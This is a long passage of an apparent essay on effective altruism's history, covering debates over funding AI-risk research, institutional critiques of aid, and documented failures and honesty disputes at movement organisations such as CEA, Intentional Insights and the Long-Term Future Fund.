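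A rough calculation supports Carey on this. In 2015 MacAskill estimated that a charity could save a life for about $3,400 by giving out malaria bed nets. At that price, the $10 million that Musk gave for AI research could have saved about 2,900 people. About 7.4 billion people were alive, so if the research cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 2.5 million, it did more good than the nets would have, even without counting future people. That probability is within Wiblin's range for the campaign volunteer.

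This version of the argument doesn't depend on 10⁵² lives, but it does require evidence that the danger is real and that the research helps. Carey moved rather quickly from a 50% chance that human-level AI is possible to a 50% chance that a given grant will prevent a disaster, though the first doesn't imply the second. He was more convincing when he said that the work included forecasting and warning politicians as well as AI research, and that it aimed to make safety techniques advance faster than AI's general abilities. MIRI had disowned Pascal's mugging, but people at the conference were still using it to win arguments, which Carey conceded was "a bit awkward".

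Matthews had called it reasonable to think that a donation had only a tiny chance of helping. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, challenged that number, which he put at 10⁻⁶⁶ after counting the zeros. For comparison, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper drifts down reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election. The researcher has also just won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplied the probabilities of these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times Matthews's number.

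Alexander thought that people who make up a number should at least check it against things they understand. He added that astronomers know roughly how often giant asteroids hit the Earth, and the chance is far higher than 10⁻⁶⁶, so Matthews would need a different reason to dismiss that risk. These are good answers to Matthews's example, but they don't provide a better figure for MIRI. If a donation is almost as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, its net effect could be very small even though neither probability is absurdly small.

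Alexander did not fully act on this calculation himself. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk and admitted that he couldn't justify giving the rest to other causes. He called this an exception he made for his sanity.

### Was AI taking over?

In a second reply, *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander disputed that AI dominated the movement. Of the 813 members in the 2014 survey, 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. The conference programme listed about thirty events, of which one was explicitly about AI and two were about existential risk more generally. He estimated that the world donated about $50 billion a year to fight global poverty and less than $5 million to reduce AI risk, so someone who says "give to AI" may only mean that AI should get more than a ten-thousandth of the total. Alexander suspected that AI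 looked dominant to Matthews because the movement was one of the few places where people gave it an equal hearing.

Alexander hadn't been at the conference, and its programme didn't show what attendees discussed informally. One of his readers pointed out that "taking over" describes a trend, which a single year's survey can't refute. Alexander answered that the trend was probably away from AI, because many early members had come from LessWrong and the movement had since broadened. He had no data for this, and later surveys contradicted him.

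In the comments, Carl Shulman gave the best account of the funding. Open Philanthropy had just given about $1 million to the Future of Life Institute's competition, while tens of millions of dollars were going to global poverty, including $25 million to the charity GiveDirectly the week before. So Matthews was right that funding was shifting toward AI, but wrong if he meant that AI already had most of it.

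Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were more conciliatory. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague wrote that people worried about AI were a minority in the movement, and that Giving What We Can, GiveWell and several other groups still worked mainly on poverty. They called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor. They also argued that reducing hunger and disease now would leave later generations better educated and more productive, which gave even people who cared mostly about the long term a reason to help. They accepted that the movement was too self-congratulatory and could be more diverse.

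A commenter on Carey's reply who favoured poverty charities was not reassured. He wrote that global poverty was "increasingly marginalised and dismissed" as a cause, and that some organisations put poverty at the front of their publicity to attract newcomers, whom they could then steer towards existential risk or movement building. He would not name the organisations, as a matter of policy, and a visa problem had kept him from the conference, so readers could check little of what he said. But he was describing how people treated each other, which Alexander's counts of donors and events could not measure. The counts also could not show whether ambitious members expected to move on from poverty to other causes, even if it received most of the money.

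### The institutional objection

Matthews wanted effective altruists to put more effort into poverty and animals. Other critics thought their approach to poverty was wrong. In July 2015, a few weeks before the conference, Boston Review published a debate on the movement that opened with an essay by Peter Singer. HistPhil's *From the Editors* (2015) lists eleven respondents, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton and the political theorists Jennifer Rubenstein and Iason Gabriel.

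Acemoglu worried that when charities take over a government's job, such as providing health care, citizens have less reason to trust the state or keep watch on it, and the state may never learn to do the job itself. He also thought that growth depends heavily on political institutions, so a group such as Amnesty International might do more to reduce poverty than anyone could measure.

Deaton's objection was harsher. He thought children were dying because of bad government and neglected health systems, and that large flows of aid could help to keep bad governments in power. He cited Rwanda, where he said President Paul Kagame won aid by providing health care for mothers and children, and used the support to sustain an oppressive regime. His advice to students who wanted to help the poor was to go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade and unfair trade deals.

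Rubenstein pointed out that Singer's movement against poverty had no role for poor people except as recipients. She developed this criticism the next year in *Lessons of Effective Altruism*. She granted that the movement's approach was better than giving on impulse, but thought its "hidden curriculum" was a reason to move beyond it.

Singer replied that effective altruists would support political reform whenever it had a higher expected value than the alternatives, even though no randomised trial could test it. Evidence that another strategy works better can't refute effective altruism, because effective altruists will adopt that strategy.

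Ben Kuhn, himself a member of the movement, objected to this reply in *The Slippery Utilitarian*. The critics had described what effective altruists did, and Singer had answered with what they would do if persuaded. A movement that can answer any criticism by promising to act on it later is hard to hold accountable. Singer's answer also had a consequence that the debate did not explore. Donors who stop insisting on trials and rely on their own estimates of expected value can fund political reform, but the same reasoning also allows them to fund research on superintelligent machines.

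### Srinivasan and the robot apocalypse

In September 2015, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* in the London Review of Books. Her review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, combined Matthews's worry about AI with the complaint about institutions.

Srinivasan thought the movement's calculations worked best on small, controlled projects and became less useful as problems became more political. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He noted that one in thirty politically ambitious students on the student's course had become members of parliament, and valued the attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asked what the same method would say about becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since nobody can estimate how likely such a different society is or how good it would be. She thought that if people have to rely on common sense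 for the biggest questions, the movement has little of its own to add to them.

She was more worried that people could use the method to reach whatever conclusion they wanted, and she gave AI as an example. Drawing on Matthews's report and Bostrom's calculation, she argued that a humanitarian movement had reasoned its way to spending more on computers. "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" she asked. She was not surprised that the argument appealed to Silicon Valley, where Thiel, Tallinn and Musk were all funding research on existential risk.

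The flattery she described is a real danger, but it doesn't fit the case perfectly. Safety researchers might enjoy thinking themselves so important, but the argument about AI risk was less flattering to the companies building AI, because it implied that their work might kill everyone.

Srinivasan's deeper charge was that effective altruism accepts the world as it is. MacAskill's book contained little about debt, trade, war, exploitation or the other forces that keep people poor, and it was always addressed to an individual deciding what to do with a salary. She granted that the movement's principles did not rule out radical politics, and said she had set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly halfway through the book. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, a post on the movement's forum, called her review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time and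 urged others to learn from it.

### McMahan, Gabriel and Berkey

The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, found Srinivasan and other philosophical critics scornful and their arguments weak. Srinivasan had complained that effective altruists treat other people's actions as fixed, but McMahan thought they were right to. "I am neither a community nor a state," he wrote, and a person can decide only their own actions. Someone could work on reforming global institutions, he argued, but might be much less likely to make a difference that way.

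McMahan wanted some people to help the poor directly while others worked for political change. He argued that condemning the first group is like condemning a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of working to remove its causes.

His argument is convincing for someone deciding where to send $500, but weaker for Moskovitz and Tuna, who had enough money to change what other people did. McMahan himself found strong evidence in the economists' work that charities can undermine governments and help dictators stay in power by keeping discontent manageable, and he told effective altruists not to ignore it.

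Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* took a middle position. It distinguished a thin version of the movement's philosophy, which says only that we should do the most good we can, from a thick version, which measures good as total welfare and relies on tools such as randomised trials. Gabriel criticised the thick version and tested it with invented cases.

In one case, a donor can help either literate men in cities or illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside. The widows and disabled people are worse off, but the men are easier to help, and helping them produces a larger total gain. A "thick" effective altruist will choose the men, and if every donor reasons this way, the people in most need will keep being passed over. Gabriel also thought that a preference for trials had led the movement to overlook campaigning. All but one of the charities that GiveWell and Giving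 What We Can recommended worked on neglected tropical diseases, where there are many trials.

He also suggested ways to fix the problems he criticized. Effective altruists could prefer the more equal option when their estimates were close, check whether a recommended project violated anyone's rights, and give different advice to donors with different values. He thought the movement deserved support if it made changes like these.

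Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, answered that Gabriel had described only part of the movement, which was much broader in its ethics, causes and methods than utilitarians funding health programmes backed by trials. AI is the clearest example of this breadth. Researchers cannot run trials on human extinction, and Open Philanthropy had relied on forecasts and conversations when it named AI a priority the year before. Gabriel's description fits GiveWell's charities well but hardly applies to Open Philanthropy's AI grants. This difference also explains why some critics called the movement too cautious about evidence while Matthews called it too speculative.

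Berkey (2017) gave the most systematic defence in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. He argued that critics who want more work on institutions face a dilemma. They may mean that reform would do more good than direct aid, in which case effective altruists can agree and act on it. Or they may mean that people should work for reform even when it would do less good, which Berkey thought implausible. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he made much the same comparison as McMahan, asking whether a doctor should leave a wounded soldier untreated to protest against the war.

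Berkey's dilemma defends the movement's principles but doesn't answer Kuhn's point about practice. Even if effective altruists would favour reform on good evidence, a critic can still ask how hard they have looked for it. The philosopher Alexander Dietz raised another difficulty in 2019. He argued that people may have obligations as members of a group, and that a theory about what each person should do with their own resources leaves these out.

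Most of this debate was about poverty. McMahan took poverty and disease to be the main concern of most effective altruists and did not discuss AI. Meanwhile, Karnofsky was joining OpenAI's board. A donor who arranges a board seat seems to have some interest in institutions, but Srinivasan could reply that this illustrates her charge that the movement tries to understand power only so as "to better align itself with it". The philosophers' disagreement about bed nets and governments does not settle whether outsiders should try to influence a powerful company from inside.

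### Matthews changes his mind

In April 2026 Matthews wrote that he had plainly been wrong in 2015. By then he had left journalism for Coefficient Giving, which had spent a great deal of money acting on the view he now endorsed. However, AI's progress since 2015 is enough to justify changing his mind.

He gave two reasons for his mistake. First, he had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for the shock. He took their failure to do so as evidence against the danger, much as Karnofsky had once done with the silence of experts. He now thinks those institutions were worse at predicting the future than he had supposed, or less interested in trying. Second, he had been biased against anything that sounded like futurism. He could think about self-driving cars, which were already on the road, but a machine that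 could outwit people required too many leaps of imagination.

Matthews now puts much more trust in the people who predicted AI's progress. He cites the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, which were very accurate about AI in 2025 but underestimated how much money AI companies would make. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. He remains very sceptical of some predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year, but no longer dismisses them outright.

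These forecasts are impressive, but they are about how fast AI would advance and how much people would spend on it. People can predict progress well without being good at predicting or preventing catastrophe. Matthews also chose his examples after seeing how they turned out, although he does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where such speculation went badly wrong. He doesn't return to Bostrom's multiplication, the movement's lack of diversity or its spending on itself. The last two complaints don't depend on how good AI has become. AI's rapid progress doesn't support the argument from 10⁵² lives, because anyone who was right to expect powerful machines could have had ordinary reasons to worry about them.

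### Being right about AI and making it safer

Several readers accepted that the movement had been right about AI's progress but asked what good being right had done. One commenter on the movement's forum, who used to think AI was a "nothingburger", could not name a breakthrough by MIRI or Redwood Research. He thought any company selling AI would have paid to make it reliable and to study how it works, whether or not effective altruists existed. He added that films such as *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier. He suspected the movement would have done more good if it had stuck to malaria nets and farm animals.

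Others replied that nets would look like a much worse purchase if AI killed everyone within a few years. They credited the movement with training researchers, staffing government AI safety institutes and starting groups that test new models. A third reader observed that these were all steps meant to lower risk, and that the sceptic had asked whether they actually lowered it. One defender conceded that nobody could yet have prevented an AI disaster, because AI had not yet been able to cause one.

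The blogger henryaj writes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the movement may have made things worse. He is a member and took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it turned out to be essential for making chatbots useful enough to sell. People from the movement also helped work out how predictably language models improve with size, which made it less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them.

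Matthews raised this possibility in 2015 when he said that safety research might defeat itself. It bears on the fourth premise of the argument he attacked. If a donor's money can speed up AI as well as make it safer, a large number of future lives makes the possible harm as enormous as the possible good.

henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The sceptics' two claims also pull against each other. If companies would have done the safety research anyway because it was good for business, they would probably have built larger models anyway for the same reason. To blame the movement for the speed of AI and give it no credit for safety, a critic has to show that it made a difference to one and not the other.

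His best evidence is the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI planned the successor to its language model GPT-2. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for the new model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to go more gradually. Amodei insisted, with support from other leaders at OpenAI. So someone from the movement's circle seems to have pushed for a faster pace against resistance, though Hao's account doesn't show how long another company would have taken to try the same thing.

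## Documented failures of movement organisations

How effective altruists ran their own organisations is much better documented than whether they sped AI up or made it safer, which is mostly guesswork. Members investigated one another, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept a public list called *Mistakes we've made*. Most of the failures from 2016 to 2018 had little to do with AI safety. The main exception was the Long-Term Future Fund, which collected donations partly for AI safety work and left nearly all of the money in the bank for more than a year.

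### Intentional Insights

Intentional Insights was a small nonprofit that promoted rational thinking and effective giving to the general public. In August 2016 Jeff Kaufman, a donor to several of the movement's charities, posted about a conversation with its founder. More than 500 comments followed, many about other doubtful behaviour. Kaufman (2016) explains in *Details Behind the InIn Document* that this discussion became the basis for an open letter, *Concerns with Intentional Insights*, which he and four others published on 24 October.

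The letter documents three kinds of deception, mostly with screenshots. One was claiming "active collaborations" with groups that had done little more than answer the organisation's questions. Giving What We Can's director asked the organisation in May to stop claiming her group's support, but its documents still named the group in mid-October.

Second, people the organisation paid wrote admiring comments on its blog, the movement's forum and LessWrong without mentioning the payment, and the founder thanked them as if they were strangers. When a LessWrong reader objected to one of these comments, he acknowledged the problem but did not disclose the others until readers found them. He also denied asking supporters to vote for his posts, but six hours later someone produced a screenshot of him doing so.

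Third, it inflated its results. A document for potential donors suggested that each article the founder wrote for one charity's website led to about 600 donations. The charity estimated that all of them together had led to two or three. The founder had taken the figure of 600 from a former employee's reference letter, but he should have been suspicious of it, because he knew that his article in a major news outlet had produced only two donations.

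Kaufman and colleagues also found that contractors were expected to work at least two unpaid hours for every paid one. At $3 an hour, the minimum on the website where he hired them, that comes to at most $1 for each hour worked. This was probably legal in the countries where they lived.

The letter is fairly careful. It withdraws some earlier accusations, including the claim that the founder had bought fake "likes" on Facebook (he had paid for ordinary advertising, which attracted fake accounts). The contributors disclosed their jobs, which included posts at CEA, Open Philanthropy and FHI. They were close colleagues judging someone on the edge of their circle, but readers could check most of the evidence.

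The founder defended himself in three long comments. He conceded that his denial about votes had been "less than fully forthcoming", adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and cut back the advertising. CEA disowned the organisation, and the movement's main Facebook group banned it.

MacAskill responded with proposals about the community's norms, including a panel to advise members on such cases. The panel could only advise, because effective altruism has no formal membership and so cannot expel anyone. Individual organisations can penalise their own staff. After GiveWell's founders themselves created a false impression of independent support in its first year, its board demoted one of them and fined each $5,000.

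Young charities often exaggerate in their publicity. It was unusual, though, that volunteers had to spend two months assembling a case because no one had the authority to investigate. The letter does not connect the affair to any AI safety grant.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

CEA launched Effective Altruism Funds in February 2017 for people who wanted experts to choose where their donations went. Its four funds covered global health, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement itself. Vaughan (2017) explained in *EA Funds beta launch* that each fund's manager would recommend grants and CEA's trustees would approve them. Donors gave up ownership of the money, so they had to trust CEA to use it as intended.

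All the managers of the EA Funds worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy ran two of the funds, one for the long-term future and one for the movement. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which could receive money from the movement fund. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) disclosed all of this.

Vaughan argued that choosing Open Philanthropy staff as fund managers meant a donation would do at least as much good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar. A manager who found nothing special to fund could give the money to a charity that Open Philanthropy already supported, and Open Philanthropy could then give that charity less and spend the difference on its next-best option. The donation might also do more good than that, because a fund could support small, odd or urgent projects that didn't suit a large foundation.

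Vaughan also warned that giving a few people control of more money could narrow the range of views guiding how it was spent and make biases more likely. CEA planned to draw no more than half of the fund managers from Open Philanthropy if the funds continued after a three-month trial. The funds did continue, but in August 2018 every manager still came from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy.

In April 2018 the website showed that the Long-Term Future Fund still held $348,167, or 95% of all the money it had received. It had made one grant, of about $14,000, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The website was probably out of date, because Beckstead reported that month that the fund had more than $1 million. Beckstead's other job, at Open Philanthropy, doesn't fully explain the delay in making grants, because the animal welfare fund's manager also worked there and that fund had kept only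 18% of its money.

One donor tried to estimate the cost of the delay. In a 2017 survey, organisations in the movement had said that money was worth 12% less to them if it arrived a year later, which comes to about $42,000 on $348,167. That figure is probably too high for the large organisations, since Beckstead thought they were no longer very short of money. Small new projects had more to lose. In April, Beckstead told them that he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals and suggested they try EA Grants, another CEA programme. But EA Grants was closed to applications, and several times that year CEA said it would open a round and then didn't.

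CEA also promised in April to publish its plans for the funds within weeks. It published them in August, after another member had complained at length. By then Beckstead had given away everything in his two funds, as Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, reported:

| Recipient | Long-Term Future Fund | Movement fund |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $174,021 | |
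| CEA | $162,537 | $56,061 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | $75,818 |
| Founders Pledge | | $393,939 |
| Total | $917,002 | $525,818 |

One short explanation covered all $1.4 million. Beckstead suggested that the recipients use the money to save their employees' time, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He did not consider university groups, because university rules make such spending difficult, which ruled out FHI and Russell's centre at Berkeley regardless of the quality of their work.

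Open Philanthropy had already published assessments of all five recipients, so donors who had hoped for less obvious choices were disappointed. CEA received $218,598 on the recommendation of one of its trustees, and its board had the final say. Donors knew about this conflict of interest but had no independent check on it.

AI safety research as a whole probably lost little. MIRI's grant equalled about 39% of what Open Philanthropy was then giving MIRI each year, and MIRI (2018) announced the grant alongside a $1.02 million gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. Most of the harm was to people who were starting something new.

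Beckstead stepped down after these grants. In CEA's August 2018 update on the funds, he explained that there were fewer good projects that Open Philanthropy couldn't support than he had expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own giving had grown so fast. CEA admitted that it had moved staff to other work early in the year and regretted not being more open about it. It no longer assumed that the funds would choose better than a well-informed donor.

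### What new managers changed

In October 2018 CEA put a team of five in charge of the Long-Term Future Fund. One member was Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board. The team planned to make grants three times a year and gave away $95,500 in November. According to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), this included $21,000 for an AI safety summer school, about $4,500 for a meeting of AI researchers and $10,000 for Ought, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded that spring.

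More than 50 smaller projects applied during a very short application period, and the team would have liked to give them about $250,000 in total. This suggests that Beckstead had missed good projects by not inviting applications, though the new managers may have had lower standards. By the spring the fund was giving out money much faster, and EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records $875,150 in a single round.

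CEA refused two of the team's recommendations in that round, so the trustees' approval was not automatic, at least by 2019. One of the two, for $28,000, would have given mathematics olympiad winners copies of Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. CEA later wrote that some recommendations that year had been outside the fund's implicit scope, and that the public had heard about them before CEA finished its checks.

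The larger team of managers still had close ties to applicants. The new chair had recently left MIRI's board and spent nearly half his working time on its projects. MIRI received $40,000, the largest grant in the November round. When CEA announced the new teams, a reader asked which managers had the research record to judge research proposals. The chair answered that he had followed the field for more than ten years and that the team would consult outside experts when needed. The field was so small that most people who knew enough to judge MIRI had probably worked with it, and an independent panel might have known too little.

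The team also relied on personal knowledge. It backed the summer school partly because of what some managers had heard privately from participants, and the researchers' meeting partly because managers had dealt with some of the organisers. This is a reasonable way to judge a $4,500 request, since a full investigation could cost more than the grant. But it favours applicants who already know the managers, and donors can't check private impressions.

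### The 2018 handbook

CEA published a second edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook* in 2018. CEA later said that the book paid much more attention to AI than to any other cause and contained little about why many members preferred global health or animals. In the previous year's survey, members who put poverty first outnumbered those who chose AI by about two and a half to one. Some readers felt that CEA was dismissing the causes they cared about.

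CEA edited the handbook to make clear that it was CEA's own project, and consulted critics before producing a later version. It concluded that the book had "ostensibly represented EA thinking as a whole" but reflected the views of some CEA staff. CEA was entitled to argue that AI mattered most, but it was wrong to present its own position as the movement's to newcomers, who were unlikely to notice.

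CEA made similar mistakes elsewhere. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website covered several causes related to the long-term future but left out global poverty. An advanced course that began in 2021 gave less attention to poverty and animals than to AI and biological risks. CEA also admits that its conferences in 2015 and 2016, before the handbook, offered no strong content on animal advocacy. Inexperience is a poor explanation for the 2021 course, which repeated the handbook's imbalance three years after readers complained, though it might explain the handbook itself.

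CEA's invitations to its annual Leaders Forum had the same slant. Over time, it invited a disproportionate number of people from organisations concerned with global catastrophic risks or the long-term future. 80,000 Hours found most of the respondents for its 2018 talent survey there, so its findings on what "leaders" needed partly reflected whom CEA had invited.

These choices probably directed some newcomers towards AI safety. They also suited CEA's main funder, Open Philanthropy, which described its June 2018 grant to CEA as support for people working on global catastrophic risks. There is no evidence that it asked for the handbook's emphasis, and CEA's staff may well have held those views anyway.

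### Other cases on CEA's list

The Pareto Fellowship was a 2016 programme for promising students and people early in their careers. Two of CEA's American staff ran it with little supervision. Some applicants said their interviews were unprofessional and made them deeply uncomfortable. Leverage Research, a separate group, and its sister organisation provided the venue and much of the teaching, which some participants hadn't expected. One of the programme's leaders appeared to be planning a romantic relationship with a participant. CEA knew of no resulting harm, but thought the plan unwise because of the difference in power.

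CEA promised a detailed review of the fellowship but never delivered one. An earlier version of its list did not mention Leverage's role, and members asked why.

EA Grants, where Beckstead had sent small projects, had worse administrative problems. Staff sometimes promised people money without properly recording the decision, and some recipients waited so long for payment that the delay contributed to financial or career difficulties. CEA hired a full-time grantmaker in 2018 and by mid-2019 was usually paying within a month of receiving bank details. It repeatedly promised an assessment of the grants but never published one. In a discussion of *Red teaming CEA's community building work*, a critic pointed to the same failure in a third programme, which funded local groups.

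CEA sent emails with fake deadlines to sell tickets for its 2016 conference, and sent others in the names of people who had not checked the contents. It now calls these messages dishonest, and the staff responsible have left.

CEA has also had problems handling complaints about conduct. The staff member whom people could approach in confidence accidentally broke confidentiality twice, in 2018 and 2021. In 2021 the team responsible for such complaints learned that one man's behaviour had made some women in the movement uncomfortable. A team member spoke to him and some of his colleagues, but CEA later judged this response inadequate. The charities that housed CEA hired an outside law firm to investigate his conduct and the team's response.

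CEA's list of its own mistakes is good evidence that they happened, because an organisation has little reason to invent failures. It is weaker evidence of how common they were, because CEA's later staff may not have known about early mistakes, and they left out most problems that affected only employees.

### Inexperience and overlapping roles

Many of the listed failures could have happened at any small charity that grew too fast. CEA had five chief executives between 2016 and 2019. At the start of 2019 it had 20 staff and at least ten substantial projects. In 2017 a payment error stopped thousands of dollars of donations from going through, and the Giving What We Can pledge form was broken for two weeks. CEA could fix such faults by hiring people, supervising them better and dropping projects. In 2020 it made Giving What We Can and EA Funds largely independent.

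Hiring more people does less to fix the overlap between funders and recipients. Beckstead was the investigator for Open Philanthropy's £2 million grant to CEA in June 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)* (2018). He was also a CEA trustee, as Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, July 2018* (2018) disclosed, and that summer he recommended further money for CEA from both of his funds. He may have been right each time, but all three decisions relied on his judgement.

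The overlap also left applicants with few independent funders. CEA planned to pass on about half of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to promising work in the community, according to its *CEA update, August 2017* (2017). A new AI safety project could therefore approach Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and CEA, and find that all three depended on the same donors or adviser. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which used Tallinn's money, was one of the few alternatives.

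Later managers of the Long-Term Future Fund reduced this dependence only gradually. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *July 2021* that Tallinn had contributed $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year. They noted that their report was "substantially delayed", so reporting was still slow after the original manager left. According to Longterm Wiki, EA Funds announced further steps to separate itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, including the resignation of the Long-Term Future Fund's chair. Vaughan had warned about concentrating money in a few hands more than six years earlier.

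## Members' charges about honesty and unchecked results

In 2017 two bloggers with friends in the movement argued that its problems went deeper than inexperience. Sarah Constantin accused some of its leaders of putting growth ahead of honesty. Ben Hoffman, who had once worked for GiveWell, charged that the movement kept asking for more trust without checking what it had achieved with the trust it already had. Constantin soon withdrew part of her charge. Hoffman's charge is harder to answer, especially for AI safety, because nobody can observe the result donors are paying for.

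### Constantin's argument

Constantin opened *EA Has A Lying Problem* by warning that a utilitarian who wants to do the most good might decide to first gather as much money and power as possible, deceiving people if it helps. The same reasoning would equally excuse deception by someone who did no good and only claimed to. She compared this to a financial bubble, in which buyers look only at the price and nobody checks what the asset is worth.

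She thought this mattered because the movement was recruiting idealistic students at universities like Stanford and Oxford, and might be teaching them that deception is a way of doing good. Apart from Intentional Insights, which the movement had already disowned, her evidence was mostly a few online comments by people at 80,000 Hours and Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends charities that help animals.

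### The dispute over the pledge

People who sign the Giving What We Can pledge promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire. In *Contra the Giving What We Can pledge* (2016), Vance gave several reasons not to sign. A flat percentage is harder on people with low incomes. She recalled that about half of the signers had been students, who could hardly know what their lives would be like in 2040. She also thought the movement relied too much on the number of pledges to measure its progress.

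Benjamin Todd, the head of 80,000 Hours, replied that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had already discussed all of this, but that explaining it in public would take a long time, could make the organisation look bad and would do little for growth or fundraising. He suggested that critics show their posts to an organisation before publishing them. In another discussion he said that criticism should meet a higher standard, because people remember it even after someone has shown it to be wrong.

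Constantin took Todd to mean that he didn't want to answer criticism and would rather people didn't make it publicly, which goes further than Todd's comments do. When Hoffman asked him in the same thread whether critics needed permission, Todd said they did not. But Constantin was right that Todd had weighed a public explanation by its effect on growth and fundraising, and left out its value to people deciding whether to sign a lifelong promise.

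Her second example was Robert Wiblin, also of 80,000 Hours. According to Vance, he had said he would "un-take" the pledge if he stopped thinking it was the best choice. Wiblin answered that people should use whichever interpretation of the pledge "produces the best outcome". He compared it to marriage vows, which people sometimes break, and suggested that autistic people might take promises more literally than others do. Constantin pointed out that Giving What We Can's website called the pledge a promise or oath that people should make with every expectation of keeping it. Paul Christiano objected that people usually promise things because they may not want to do them later, so a promise to give only if your future self wants to is empty.

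MacAskill defended a middle position on how binding the pledge is, in the comments on Hoffman's post *Between honesty and perjury*. He argued that if you promise to collect a friend's children from school, you have a strong reason to do it, but you may break the promise in an emergency. Wiblin said that he agreed with MacAskill and had written his own comments in a minute or two each. Both were astonished that anyone understood the pledge differently. An autistic man who had argued against Wiblin said he hadn't found a remark about autism dismissive.

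The confusion could do harm even though none of this was lying. Hoffman pointed out that people who took the pledge literally would end up giving more than friends who had signed it thinking they could leave. The pledge count would also combine different kinds of commitment. MacAskill agreed to write a clarification.

### The dispute over leaflets

Constantin's strongest example was the millions of leaflets that animal charities hand out, mostly to students, asking people to eat less meat. ACE's website described the evidence for leafleting as "among the strongest bodies of evidence bearing on animal advocacy methods". That may have been true, but only because the evidence for other methods was also poor. Constantin cited a study in which one of 486 students who had seen a leaflet became vegetarian. The study had no control group, so that student might have changed anyway. ACE's own controlled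 study found that people who got a leaflet ate no less meat, eggs and dairy than people who didn't.

Jacy Reese, who defended the estimate, agreed that it had serious problems but said that weak evidence was still evidence, and he counted intuition as evidence too. Constantin replied that his intuition might help him decide what to do but gave nobody else a reason to donate. She called the figure from Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) made up, and therefore a lie, which was too strong. ACE's *Response to a Recent Critique of Our Research* explains that staff derived it from their reading of a 2013 study by Farm Sanctuary and Humane League Labs. That was still thin support, and The Humane League, which handed out leaflets itself, was one of the charities ACE recommended.

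In its answers to critics, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) conceded the most important point, that its 2014 report was too positive about leaflets and no longer reflected its views. It said that in 2016 it had chosen to spend its limited staff time on other work instead of updating the report. Critics had complained publicly since at least 2015. According to Hoffman, ACE put a warning on the page only after Constantin's essay.

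ACE then did a much better study, *Leafleting Intervention Report* (Greig, 2017), which pooled six randomised trials. The results for red meat, poultry, fish, eggs and dairy were all consistent with leaflets having no effect, though most showed leaflet recipients eating slightly more. The odds of being vegetarian were 0.85 times as high among people who got a leaflet (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.46), so leaflets might have halved the odds or raised them by almost half. All six trials had serious weaknesses, and Animal Charity Evaluators (2017) warned readers not to treat the figures as robust.

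*Concerns with ACE research*, a later post on the movement's forum, describes how ACE had judged humane education, another kind of outreach, to be about five times as effective as leafleting. When ACE's estimate for leafleting became slightly negative, ACE kept multiplying it by five, which made humane education look five times as harmful as leafleting.

### What Constantin took back

Constantin published a follow-up within days. "None of the things I quoted were lies," she wrote, and said "dishonesty" would have been a better word for her title. She accepted that Todd was not against criticism and that she had put words in his mouth. She had said in a comment that she exaggerated on purpose, but she now called that comment untrue and an emotional outburst. She still thought she had read Wiblin correctly.

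She also defended her use of a few bad examples. If several members of a government make racist remarks, she argued, it's fair to suspect a wider problem without doing a survey. Such examples justify looking further but can't show how common the problem is. She had chosen quotations that she and her friends already thought unusually bad, and she found most discussion in the movement respectful and open to criticism.

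The replies gave Constantin some new evidence. One respected member asked how many lives it was worth losing to treat potential donors with more respect, if persuading "easy marks" would save more people. Constantin answered that she was not a utilitarian and thought honesty should come first, and she apologised for not saying so earlier. But she thought utilitarians also had a reason to be honest, because they can correct each other's mistakes only if they don't exaggerate.

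### Does bad criticism cost more than bad praise?

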